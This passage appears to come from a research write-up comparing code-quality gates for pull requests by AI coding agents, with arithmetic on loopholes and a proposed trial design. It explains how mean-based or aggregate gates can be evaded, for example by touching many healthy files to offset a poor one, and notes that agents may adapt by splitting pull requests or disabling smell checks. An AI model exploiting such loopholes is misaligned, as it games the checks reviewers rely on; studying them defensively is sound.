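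A gate based on a plain mean is easy to get around. It passes a file that scores 3.0 as long as the agent also touches at least eight that score 9.8. Weighting the mean by changed lines makes the gate harder to get around, but it still passes any pull request with less than about 12% of its changed lines in the poor file. That is acceptable if risk grows with the number of changed lines, but a single wrong line in a payment system can be disastrous.

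Gating on the lowest file score catches every poor file but requires many more reviews. If one file in ten scores below 9 and agents choose files at random, 65% of pull requests with ten files will fail. Large pull requests would nearly always go to a person, who would have to read every file even if only one scored poorly. Judging each file separately avoids this, but a reviewer who sees only one file may miss a mistake in how it works with the others.

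The best gate depends partly on whether risk comes with each file or with each changed line, which neither study measured. With Qwen's break rates, for example, if a file's risk doesn't depend on how much of it the agent changes, the poor file accounts for only 14% of the expected breaks, because there are nine healthy files. If risk is also proportional to the number of changed lines, the poor file accounts for 77%. A file that scores 3.0 may be much riskier than the unhealthy files in that experiment, which would raise both figures.

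CodeScene's gates for pull requests instead check whether scores have declined. According to CodeScene's *Your Team's Automated Defense Against Technical Debt* (2025), one of the stricter settings fails a pull request if any file's score drops. CodeScene's *Setting up the Pull Request Integration for Context-Aware Quality Gates* describes a basic setting that checks for declines only in hotspots, the files where developers do most of their work. If the agent in the example left all ten scores unchanged, it would pass this check, even though it worked mostly in a file that scores 3.0.

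A gate that requires a minimum code-quality score mostly tests the code the agent was given, while a gate that blocks declines in the score tests the agent's changes. In the 465 pull requests, the median agent had written at most 4.2% of the code behind its score, and under 1% where the score was below 4. A company could use the score's level to decide who should review an edit and the decline to decide whether to accept it. The decline is least informative in the worst files, where an agent can add many code smells without lowering a score that is already near the minimum. Counting smells would work better for those files.

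Gullstrand Heander and colleagues suggest blocking a change if it lowers the aggregate score of the files it touches, or leaves them below a target. With an aggregate, gains in one file can offset damage in another. If an agent changes equal numbers of lines in two files, raising one from 8 to 10 and lowering the other from 5 to 3.5, the mean rises from 6.5 to 6.75. Checking each file separately would catch the decline.

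### A trial to compare the gates

To find out which gate prevents the most harm per human review, researchers could run all the gates on the same pull requests without letting them block anything. They would record each score, have people review a random sample of edits without seeing the scores, and follow the merged code for several months. The trial should include pull requests that maintainers reject. All 465 pull requests in the study of token costs had been merged, but maintainers merged only 71% of the collection they came from, according to *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026).

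Evaluations should also compare the gates with simpler rules, such as reviewing the longest files, those with the most code smells, or a random selection. Another useful baseline is a file's history, such as how often it has changed and how many people have worked on it. It Will Never Work in Theory's *How, and Why, Process Metrics Are Better* (2013) summarises a study of 85 releases of 12 open-source projects, in which such measures generally predicted defects better than measures of the code itself.

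Harm should include damage to later work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave coding agents chains of twenty requests taken from real projects' histories. Agents that could complete most of the requests individually finished only about half of the chains, because they built later work on mistakes they hadn't noticed. Agents asked to review code could barely tell correct code from incorrect code, so people should review the code in the trial.

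All the gates need the same budget of review time, since a gate that sends everything to a person will always catch the most. The measure would then be

harm prevented per hour = severity-weighted harm that reviewers stop ÷ hours they spend reviewing

Suppose 200 of 10,000 edits are harmful and reviewers have time for 2,000. If they chose edits at random, they would review about 40 harmful ones. If edits to the lowest-scoring fifth of files were 1.45 times as risky as the rest (the ratio for Qwen), a CodeHealth gate would send them about 53. But if those edits took a third longer to review, reviewers would get through no more harmful edits per hour than with random selection. That could easily happen, given how long the unhealthy files were in the 465 pull requests.

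With these risks, such a trial would need outcomes for about 17,500 independent edits to have an 80% chance of detecting that edits to low-scoring files are riskier. If clustering by repository halves the information in each edit, the number rises to 35,000. Researchers can save effort by reviewing mainly the edits on which the gates disagree, such as those in the ten-file example, because edits that every gate would pass or every gate would stop don't help show which gate is better.

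Researchers could then randomly assign the best gates to repositories in real use, to test whether they still work once people and agents adapt to them, for example by splitting up pull requests or switching off code-smell checks. The trial would also need repeating with stronger agents. Unhealthy code raised the break rate by 9 to 15 percentage points for the mid-sized models but probably by no more than 4 for Claude Code. When the gap is that small, random checks might prevent nearly as much harm as any gate based on CodeHealth.
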